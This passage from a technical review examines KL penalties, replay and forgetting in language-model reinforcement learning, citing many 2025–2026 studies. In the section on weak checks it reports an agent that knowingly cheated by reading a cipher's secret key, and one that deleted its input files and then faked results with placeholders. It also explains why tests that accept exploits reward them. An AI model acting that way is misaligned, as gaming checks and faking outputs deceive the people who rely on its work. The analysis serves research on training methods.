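| 0% | 24.8% | 20.3% | 37.1% | 50.2% | 1.509 |
| 0.5% | 24.3% | 16.5% | 40.0% | 62.0% | 1.348 |
| 2% | 24.0% | 15.4% | 40.7% | 67.0% | 1.308 |
| 5% | 23.9% | 15.9% | 40.8% | 65.1% | 1.288 |

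Reinforcement learning alone caused mild forgetting. MMLU scores barely changed, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 31.2% to 27.9%. Adding a little text reversed the rise in loss and raised the science scores well above their starting level, while mathematics performance dropped only slightly.

Song, Zhang and colleagues also tried KL penalties toward the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Stronger penalties reduced the rise in loss on midtraining text, but the strongest also substantially lowered mathematical accuracy. No penalty they tested matched mixing on mathematics, SciQ, MMLU and loss together.

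This supports OpenAI's conclusion with a different reward and a newer training method. But the comparison partly measures continued improvement, because the mixed-in text taught the model more about science, whereas a KL penalty aims to keep its predictions as they were. To test preservation alone, one would check whether any penalty kept the loss near 1.435 without hurting mathematics. If the penalty covered only mathematical responses, as is usual in reinforcement learning, the two methods also differ in both inputs and target, as they did in OpenAI's comparison.

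Using text as the target hurt coding accuracy. Mathematical training alone raised it from 16.5% to 20.3%, but mixing in 0.5% midtraining text removed the gain. When the researchers took the main code sources out of that text, accuracy rose to 18.7%, so the code was apparently part of the problem. Reducing the share of midtraining text to zero by halfway through training, while keeping the same average share over the run, gave 18.9% but kept less of the improvement in loss.

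In a smaller experiment, they added actual pretraining text while training a 124-million-parameter model on logic puzzles. The loss on pretraining text fell, but so did puzzle accuracy in most comparisons, and the gains on general benchmarks were small. When the text loss was weighted separately, the best coefficient varied between configurations, as the Qwen team's warning would suggest. Lin and colleagues had already found that simple replay protected translation less well than weight averaging, so pretraining text can't be relied on to prevent every loss of ability.

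Some researchers are instead trying to make the ordinary penalty more selective. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using whether answers are correct to decide where the penalty applies. This could let a model correct its mistakes while staying close to behaviour that already works. However, correctness feedback on mathematical problems doesn't measure whether the model has kept unrelated abilities, such as translating French.

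## Whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting

A KL penalty on the training prompts can prevent forgetting only if a model that stays close to its starting point on the new task also keeps its old abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this is the case. They propose an "empirical forgetting law", in which the amount a model forgets depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

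where $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning. This is a forward KL, whereas the usual penalty is a reverse KL. It needs no prompts from the old tasks, so if the law holds widely, developers could estimate forgetting without knowing which abilities to test.

### The evidence for a forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning from a pass-or-fail reward, without a KL penalty. For the language models, they used GRPO, which makes a response more likely if it scores better than other responses to the same prompt. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task.

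As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval, barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. They fell most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses on the benchmarks. The robot model showed the same difference in how well it opened and closed drawers.

To look for a cause, the team used a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They pretrained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so a network shown a 4 could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, while SFT used one arbitrary labelling, such as 0 for every even digit. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

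The results from both methods fell on a single curve when plotted against KL. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96 for the toy task and 0.71 for the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter in the language models to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, but real differences between tasks could also produce it.

On the toy task, they also tested other predictors:

| Measure of change | R² |
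|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by Fisher information on the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Total change in weights (L1) | 0.34 |

Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, so the law's use of forward KL is not a strong objection to the usual penalty. The weak result for the Fisher-scaled measure is more surprising, because for small weight changes this measure approximates the KL on the old task's inputs, which should be the best predictor. The runs may have moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

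The strongest evidence that KL matters in itself comes from changing the SFT labels. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for an image of a 4, and the pretrained network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The nearest fully accurate policy gives each even digit 0.2, at a reverse KL of 0.11 nats. A policy that always answers 0 is just as accurate but is 1.71 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the nearest fully accurate policy for every image and drew SFT labels from it. Models trained on these "oracle" labels forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore avoid forgetting if its labels require little change to the model's outputs.

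Ordinary SFT trains on labels from people or other models, which may be far from what the starting model would produce. Reinforcement learning instead samples the model's own responses and makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model among those that succeed at the task. Neural networks generally don't satisfy one of these assumptions, which concerns the shape of the set of possible policies.

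### A weaker relation across tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, but their results support KL less well as a predictor. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following (IFEval), MMLU questions, or Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. They compared three methods:

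- SFT on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model
- Self-SFT, on correct responses that the starting model had written
- GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05

For the two smallest models, they estimated the forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. Each cell below gives the drop, followed by the KL in parentheses. The drop is the average loss, in percentage points, on tasks other than the one trained on.

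| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B | MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B | Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

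Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and the drop is only 0.52, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation. Within a single task the correlation is higher, at 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for each of the others. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between GRPO, which is low on both measures, and the two kinds of SFT. KL is a poor predictor of which kind of SFT forgets more, since the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six comparisons.

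A KL that is safe on one task may also be unsafe on another. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 nats after Self-SFT on MMLU, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6 nats after GRPO on Countdown.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler method that does not compare responses with one another, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little in most cases. SFT forgot little or nothing when the model generated new training responses at the start of each pass through the data. These results are a limited test of the KL penalty, though, because GRPO without it usually left almost no forgetting to reduce.

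Self-SFT looks like a counterexample to the oracle result. Sampling from the starting model and keeping only the correct responses gives the nearest successful policy in reverse KL, so training on those responses should change the model very little. Yet Llama lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU. This may be because the trained model did not end up near the policy that its data came from. Its measured KL was 39.3 nats, against 4.1 for GRPO. It trained on at most five responses per prompt over two passes, so it may have learned those particular samples instead of the distribution behind them. Thinking Machines saw similar drift when it fine-tuned a model on its own samples. Fresh sampling can correct such drift, so on-policy data may reduce forgetting largely by keeping the KL small. The two explanations would then be compatible, and an explicit penalty would add little because sampling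 would already prevent most of the drift.

The relation looks weaker still when models learn from documents. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned chat models on invented news stories or biomedical texts. They correlated KL on the training domain with declines in instruction-following and mathematics. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, and three were negative. Each was calculated from only six fine-tuned models, too few for any to differ reliably from zero, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the law.

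Adding a KL penalty to this fine-tuning also had mixed effects. On the news stories, it nearly eliminated a 13-point loss in mathematics for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it recovered only 3 of the 25 points lost, and for Llama 8B it made the loss in instruction-following slightly worse.

### What distance on new prompts leaves out

Distance does determine forgetting if developers measure it on the old task's own prompts. Suppose a model has learned an old task perfectly, so that its predictions $p_A$ match how often each answer is right. If later training changes them to $p_B$, the model's average loss on that task rises by

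$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_A}\big[\log p_A(y) - \log p_B(y)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(p_A \,\|\, p_B)$$

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) uses this identity to define forgetting as a KL on old data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound for rewards between 0 and 1. If $K$ is the forward KL per response on the old prompts, the average reward on those prompts can change by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. At 0.02 nats the change is at most 0.1, but at 2 nats the bound allows the average reward to fall from 1 to 0.

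The law therefore depends on whether KL on new prompts tracks KL on old ones. For a small change $d$ in the weights,

$$\frac{\text{KL on old prompts}}{\text{KL on new prompts}} \approx \frac{d^\top F_{\text{old}}\, d}{d^\top F_{\text{new}}\, d}$$

where $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are the Fisher matrices on the two sets of prompts. If every run moves the weights in similar directions, this ratio is roughly constant and KL on the new task predicts forgetting well. The digit experiment comes close to meeting this condition, because every run used one network, one new task and one old task. Changing the tasks changes the ratio, which may be why Chen and colleagues' correlation is lower across tasks than within them.

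KL on the training prompts can fail to predict forgetting when an old skill shares weights with the new task but not its prompts. In the earlier toy model of French translation, the same KL could leave the translation intact or mostly ruin it, depending on how strongly the two tasks shared a weight. Sharing alone does not break the relation, which held for the digit and clothing tasks even though they shared a network. The degree of sharing also has to vary between the cases a developer compares.

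Forgetting does vary between the abilities of a real model. After plain fine-tuning on the invented news, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments lost 25.4 points on hard mathematics and 14.9 on instruction-following. It lost only 1.4 on BIG-Bench Hard and gained 0.9 on MuSR, another reasoning test. All four changes come from one model with one KL on its training data, so the KL could not have predicted which ability would decline. A better predictor was how much post-training had improved each ability, which had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98 with the later loss in three models and 0.56 in a fourth.

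*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) finds that tasks interfere most when they use the same internal features in conflicting ways, and least when they use separate features. KL divergence measured only on the new task does not distinguish these cases.

An anchor can also stop distance from predicting forgetting by changing the direction in which the weights move. In the two-weight example, the anchored model with the lowest KL on the training prompts was the most damaged. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their language-model runs, so those runs can't show whether KL still predicts forgetting when a developer penalizes it directly.

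*CRAFT* (2026) is a method for learning tasks in sequence that merges each new task's update into a shared one, giving less weight to updates that drifted further. Across 11 tasks, the correlation changed sign, and forgetting fell as the KL before merging rose (rank correlation −0.65). This does not directly contradict the law, which concerns the final model, but a KL recorded during training can mislead a developer who later merges or otherwise changes the weights.

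Luo, Wang and colleagues tested the penalty itself by training models on five image-and-text reasoning tasks in sequence. The table compares average accuracy just after the model learned each task with average accuracy at the end:

| Model | KL penalty on the current task | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | No | 55.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Yes | 48.8% | 42.3% |
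| Qwen3-VL 4B | No | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Yes | 58.7% | 52.2% |

Luo, Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. Their results are slightly more favorable to the penalty. With it, the average fall between the two columns shrank from 11.6 to 6.5 points in the smaller model and from 10.9 to 6.5 in the larger. In the smaller model, however, the penalty reduced learning more than it reduced forgetting, so final accuracy was lower.

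The experiment is also evidence that reinforcement learning without an anchor can cause forgetting. After unpenalized GRPO on all five tasks, the larger model's average on 11 other benchmark measures fell from 59.5% to 53.1%.

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger KL on the new task should disrupt old knowledge. Later theory does not necessarily explain it either. For instance, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law when it derives how much a form of self-distillation will forget, so the derivation adds no evidence for the law.

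### Old and new behaviour as two modes

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why on-policy training causes less forgetting. They represented a model's possible outputs as points on a line, with one cluster, or mode, for old behaviour and another for new behaviour. When the learner could represent only one mode, it forgot slightly less with forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, than with reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning. When it could represent both, reverse KL moved the new mode into place and left the old one nearly intact, while forward KL took probability from the old mode. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the learner already produced.

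Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into a theory. In its simplest form, the model already knows both modes perfectly and has to learn only the old mode's weight $w$:

$$q_w(y) = w\,p_{\text{old}}(y) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{new}}(y)$$

The calculation is easiest when the two modes have separate supports, meaning that no response belongs to both. On new responses the model's probability is then just $(1-w)\,p_{\text{new}}$, so the loss for SFT on new data alone is

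$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, q_w) = \log \frac{1}{1-w}$$

The loss is 0.69 at $w = 0.5$, 0.11 at $w = 0.1$ and zero at $w = 0$. When no training example contains an old response, any probability on old responses raises the loss, so SFT drives the old weight $w$ toward zero even though the model represents the old behaviour perfectly. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the same happens when the modes overlap.

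The old mode may vanish slowly. If gradient descent with very small steps adjusts the log-odds of $w$, and the supports are separate, $w$ shrinks at a rate of $w^2(1-w)$. Falling from 0.5 to 0.1 then takes about 10 units of training time, and falling from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 103. A run that stops early could therefore keep some of the old behaviour.

Replay changes where training is heading. If a fraction λ of the examples come from the old mode, the loss becomes, with separate supports,

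$$\lambda \log\frac{\lambda}{w} + (1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{1-w}$$

which is zero only at $w = \lambda$. Replaying 5% old data gives the old mode a weight of 5%, even if it had 75% before. The old data has to be in the training examples. Adding a fixed share of the old mode to the model's output only sets a floor, and training still drives the learned weight to zero.

The theory behind this result has no prompts, so old and new responses always compete for the same probability. It describes a change of style well, such as long answers replacing short ones to the same request. But a French prompt indicates which behaviour applies, so even if only 5% of the training text is French, the model can learn to answer such prompts correctly every time. This is why any γ above zero fully restored the translation in the toy model for pretraining-loss mixing.

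Reverse KL behaves differently because the target can contain both modes. If the target gives the old mode a share $s$, then with separate supports

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_w \,\|\, p_s) = w \log\frac{w}{s} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-s}$$

The minimum is at $w = s$, so the model keeps the old mode at the target's share. For overlapping bell-shaped modes, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also bound how strongly training pulls a correctly placed old mode away from its position. The bound contains a factor of $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where δ is the distance between the modes in standard deviations. The factor is 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

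That protection relies on each mode having its own parameters, but a language model's abilities share weights. The theory therefore leaves out weight sharing, which is what makes distance on new prompts an unreliable predictor of forgetting.

Replay can still help with reverse KL because a batch of sampled responses can miss the old mode entirely. If the old mode's weight has fallen to 0.01, a batch of 64 responses contains none from the old mode 53% of the time, and the update then reflects only the new task. Replacing 5% of the samples with old data lowers this chance to about 2%. Reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient the same, so this kind of replay makes training steadier without changing its target.

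The reverse-KL result also assumes what an anchor is supposed to supply: a target that already includes the old behaviour. With a KL penalty, the target is the reference policy reweighted by reward. If the reference gives the old mode a share $s_0$, and new responses earn $\Delta$ more reward than old ones, the old mode's share in the target is

$$s = \frac{s_0}{s_0 + (1-s_0)\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

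For $s_0 = 0.75$ and $\Delta = 1$, the share is 0.65 at β = 2, 0.29 at β = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at β = 0.1. Reverse KL would reproduce each of these targets, including the last, in which the old behaviour has almost disappeared. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find the same dependence in TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single hard problem with a penalty toward a fixed reference. There, the old mode survives if the penalty is strong enough and collapses if it is too weak.

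If the training prompts never exercise an ability, such as French translation, the penalty never compares the fine-tuned model with the reference policy on that ability, even though the reference policy's outputs would be the right target.

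## The case for reinforcement learning without a reference policy

Many developers who train models to reason or use tools now set β to zero. Lambert describes this as common in recipes that reward checked answers, and Ackermann and colleagues name the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for models that call tools while they reason, lists a KL coefficient of 0.0, as does *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for command-line agents.

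A policy trained without a KL penalty doesn't always keep drifting from its reference. Lambert shows a public run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in which reward rose over about a million episodes with the penalty coefficient β set to 0. The KL from the reference rose at first and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy.

The case for dropping the penalty rests on three premises:

- Checked answers are harder to exploit than a learned reward.
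- The penalty slows learning and preserves mistakes.
- In long tool-using runs, the dangerous drift is away from the model that generated the samples, not away from the starting model.

None of these premises is about forgetting, so all three could be true and an unpenalized model could still lose its French.

### Checked answers and learned rewards

A learned reward model becomes less reliable as responses move away from its training data, but a program that compares an answer with the correct one doesn't have this problem. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models either with a program that checked each answer and its format, or with a language model judge that could see the correct answer and graded answers from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

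| Regularization | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the penalty had no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points. With the judge, the larger model did far worse than before training unless something restrained it. These results support the premise, although only the smaller model's are averages of several runs.

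Gradient regularization did best in all four columns and needs no reference policy. It penalizes large reward gradients, which steers training toward regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to lie outside such regions. If they are right, training without a KL penalty can still use regularization to discourage exploits.

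Checks can also be weak. Ivison and colleagues used language models to generate more than 13,000 command-line tasks, each with tests for the solution. A second model flagged 76.4% of the tasks as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as giving away the answer in the starting files. Training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line problems, from 49.4% to 59.8%. Training on repaired tasks raised it to 65.6%, so the model still got most of the gain when trained with the weak tests.

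The trained agent also took some shortcuts. When asked to break a cipher, it imported the secret key from the program's internals, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the answer anyway. That attempt scored zero, as did one on another task where it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholders and wrote the results by hand.

A KL penalty might not have stopped this. Suppose the reference policy finds a genuine solution 5% of the time and an exploit 5% of the time, and the tests accept both. The optimal policy under the penalty raises both probabilities by the same factor, because both earn the same reward. A policy that always used the exploit would have a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the reference. At β = 0.005, the penalty would be 0.015 points of reward, compared with 1 point for passing the tests.

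A check can also reject good answers. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate websites and phones from recorded demonstrations. Several actions may be valid on a screen, but the reward counts only the demonstrated one as correct. Suppose an agent opens a search page through an icon half the time and through a menu the other half, and the demonstration used the icon. If the agent learned to always click the icon, its offline score would double from 50% to 100%, but it wouldn't complete any more tasks. A penalty with β = 1 would hold the icon's share at 73%.

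Yang and colleagues report that a moderate KL penalty made offline scores a better guide to success in live use. They accept that dropping the penalty often helps in standard training with checked answers, so they disagree with those who drop it about which tasks have good enough checks. Their 4-billion-parameter agent gained 15.6 points on AndroidWorld, a test of completing tasks on a phone. That gain comes from the whole recipe, including new supervised data, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

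### What the penalty holds in place

The complaint that a penalty preserves mistakes has an exact form. Let $q$ be the reference policy's probability of a correct response to some prompt and $Z$ the current policy's. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the forward KL into three parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, Z) + q\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^+ \,\|\, \pi^+) + (1-q)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^- \,\|\, \pi^-)$$

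Here $\pi^+$ is the policy's distribution over correct responses, and $\pi^-$ is its distribution over incorrect ones. The $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, Z)$ term penalizes any change in overall accuracy, including an improvement. If accuracy rises from 20% to 90% and nothing else changes, the penalty is 1.36 nats. The term with $\pi^-$ penalizes changes to the mix of incorrect responses, which nobody has a reason to preserve.

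With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the paper shows that the best achievable accuracy is below 1 whenever the reference is imperfect:

$$Z_{\text{reverse}} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{1}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}$$

For a reference that is right 10% of the time, the two formulas give:

| β | Best accuracy with reverse KL | Best accuracy with forward KL |
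|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 1, to over 40 decimal places | 0.991 |

The gap is usually tiny at the values of β that developers use, particularly for the ordinary reverse KL. It matters more for problems the reference almost never solves. If the reference's chance $q$ of solving a problem is one in a million, the best accuracy with reverse KL is 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05.

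The theorem therefore can't explain most reports that a small penalty slows learning. Those reports concern how much a policy improves in a limited number of updates, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with the answer-checking program, the penalty clearly held back the smaller model but not the larger one.

The paper's remedy, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), keeps only the part of the penalty that concerns correct responses:

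1. Before training, the reference policy answers a set of prompts, and a checker keeps the correct responses.
2. During training, the current policy answers some of the same prompts alongside its new task.
3. The loss raises the probability of the stored correct responses and lowers that of the policy's own correct responses. The two pushes cancel on average when the mixes match.

The optimal policy under CoKL has perfect accuracy and the same mix of correct responses as the reference policy. A reverse KL penalty approaches the same optimum as β shrinks toward zero, so the case for CoKL depends on how it performs in practice.

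The team trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat. In the table, "math kept" is 100 if chat training left the mathematics score unchanged and 0 if the score fell as far as it did without a penalty. "Chat gained" is 100 if chat improved as much as it did without a penalty.

| Anchor | Math kept (0.6B / 1.7B / 4B) | Chat gained (0.6B / 1.7B / 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
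| Reverse KL | 68 / 26 / −340 | 85 / 102 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 73 / 45 | 93 / 98 / 102 |
| Training on stored correct responses | 74 / 73 / 43 | 95 / 98 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 75 / 46 | 101 / 101 / 104 |

CoKL had the best average of the two measures at every model size, but it preserved only slightly more mathematical ability than ordinary forward KL. Its clearest advantage was in the smallest model's chat score. The largest differences were between forward and reverse KL. With reverse KL, the 4-billion-parameter model forgot more than it did with no penalty. The score of −340 may represent a small drop in accuracy, since the scale depends on how much the unpenalized model lost.

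Most of CoKL's protection came from the stored responses. Removing the term that raises their probability cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's retention from 75 to 4. Those responses need checkable answers, so their prompts were presumably mathematics problems. If so, CoKL works here as a kind of replay, and a developer has to know in advance which ability to store responses for. CoKL also retains a trade-off that the theory removes, since a larger coefficient protected mathematics better but restricted learning to chat.

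A tiny penalty may also help preserve variety. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose the model initially uses one valid strategy 50% of the time, another valid one 30%, and an invalid one 20%. With a penalty that shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, the valid strategies end at 62.5% and 37.5%, the same ratio as before. Without any penalty, the model ends up using only the strategy that started at 50%.

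When two strategies are both valid, reward alone favours neither. But each update raises a successful strategy's score in proportion to how often the policy already uses it, so the more common one becomes even more common. This describes an idealized policy trained to convergence, and a real run may stop long before the policy collapses onto one strategy.

Reinforcement learning does somewhat narrow the range of strategies that real models use. Cheng and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. This comparison can't show whether a penalty for diverging from a reference policy would have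 preserved more variety.

### Drift from the model that wrote the samples

Agent tasks vary greatly in length, and a system that waits for the slowest one wastes computing time. Developers therefore often let one set of machines keep generating responses while another updates the weights. In this asynchronous training, the sampler, the model that wrote a response, may be several updates older than the model that learns from it. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the software for generating text can also compute different probabilities from the training software, even when both have identical weights.

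A policy's drift from the sampler and its drift from the starting model are separate quantities. On the first update, the policy is identical to the starting model, but its probabilities may already differ from those the sampler recorded. After a thousand updates, it may be far from the starting model and almost identical to the latest sampler.

The mismatch matters because the reward gradient is an average over responses from the current policy. If the responses come from another model, each must be weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the other model. Small errors in this ratio accumulate over a long response. If each token's log-ratio has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total error has a standard deviation of 2.56 over 65,536 tokens, the longest response that Ivison and colleagues allow. A typical weight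 could then be wrong by a factor of about 13.

One way to control this is to ignore the tokens on which the sampler and the trainer disagree most. Ivison and colleagues use a method called DPPO, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each sampled token. They mask tokens for which the difference exceeds 0.1, so those tokens add nothing to the update, while the rest of the response still contributes.

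| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 4 |

A threshold of 0.1 on the difference masks the token in the top row and keeps the one below it. A rule that allowed ratios up to 1.2 would keep the top token and mask the rare one below it, although the change to the rare token hardly affects what the policy writes.

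*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese model, describes agent training that limits the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the token was sampled. The system records the earlier probability during sampling, so it doesn't need to keep old versions of the model.

With masking alone, Ivison and colleagues' training runs often collapsed after about 300 updates. They reduced the mismatch by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, and found that larger groups of responses per prompt also helped. Fixing unreliable test environments sometimes allowed a run that would have collapsed at 300 updates to train smoothly to 1,000. These fixes support the premise that the main danger came from how the samples and rewards were produced, but the revised paper doesn't compare them with a KL penalty.

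*A Comedy of Estimators* gives evidence for keeping a reference policy. In asynchronous training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, training was unstable without a KL penalty toward a reference. It was stable when the penalty used either the plain log-ratio in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss. Two other placements of the same estimators failed to stabilize training. Some developers may therefore have dropped the penalty after trying a version that didn't work.

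A limit on drift from the sampler, like PPO's limit on each update, doesn't cap the total drift. In the quadratic approximation to KL, 100 updates of 0.001 nats each produce a total KL of about 0.1 nats if their directions are random, but 10 nats if they all point the same way.

### Resetting the reference

Developers can also keep the penalty and periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each reset. The first round multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the second multiplies the result by the same factor again. After $i$ rounds,

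$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a single run with a coefficient of β/$i$. In the earlier example, where a good response starts at 10%, four rounds at β = 2 raise it to 45%, the same as one run at β = 0.5. Zhang's method takes this idea further by using the sampler itself as the reference in the KL term.

If this were all that resets did, a weaker fixed penalty would work equally well. Ackermann and colleagues tested that on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the judge of true quality. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β matched training with resets. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries:

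| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They attribute the gains to what happens between resets. The reward gradient grows sharply after a reset and shrinks once the reward levels off. As the gradient shrinks, the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's responses. Continuing to train after the reward levels off therefore seems useful, and a weaker β doesn't reproduce this benefit.

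The advantage did not carry over to the experiment on general instructions. There, resets came within half a point of a fixed reference for the two smaller Qwen models and did 3.6 points worse for the largest. Resets also require many more updates.

Resetting the reference to the current policy can make lost abilities harder to recover. If the policy has become worse at French by the time of the reset, the new reference is worse at it too, and the penalty will then resist any recovery. To preserve old abilities, the procedure has to keep using the original model in some way, as in WARP, where Ramé and colleagues average back toward earlier weights.

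### What the recipes measured

Ivison and colleagues tested their 9-billion-parameter agent on tasks outside its training set. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software, rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. Its score on AIME competition mathematics rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it had learned to use the command line for geometry problems. These gains show useful transfer, but the agent had a command line in both tests, so they reflect skills close to the one it was trained on and provide little evidence about translation or factual recall.

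Cheng and colleagues tested more widely, covering coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other benchmarks one improved while the other got worse, so gains in mathematics were a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

Their theory suggests that a tiny penalty wouldn't prevent such losses. Suppose a task outside the training set needs strategy B, which the model initially chooses 70% of the time, while all the training problems need strategy A. If the model represents the two kinds of prompt similarly enough, its new preference for A carries over to the outside task, and its success there falls toward zero. A vanishing penalty doesn't prevent this because it preserves the balance only among strategies that training rewards, and training doesn't reward B.

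Direct comparisons of forgetting with and without a penalty have given conflicting results. Removing the penalty usually made little difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments but increased forgetting in those of Luo, Wang and colleagues.

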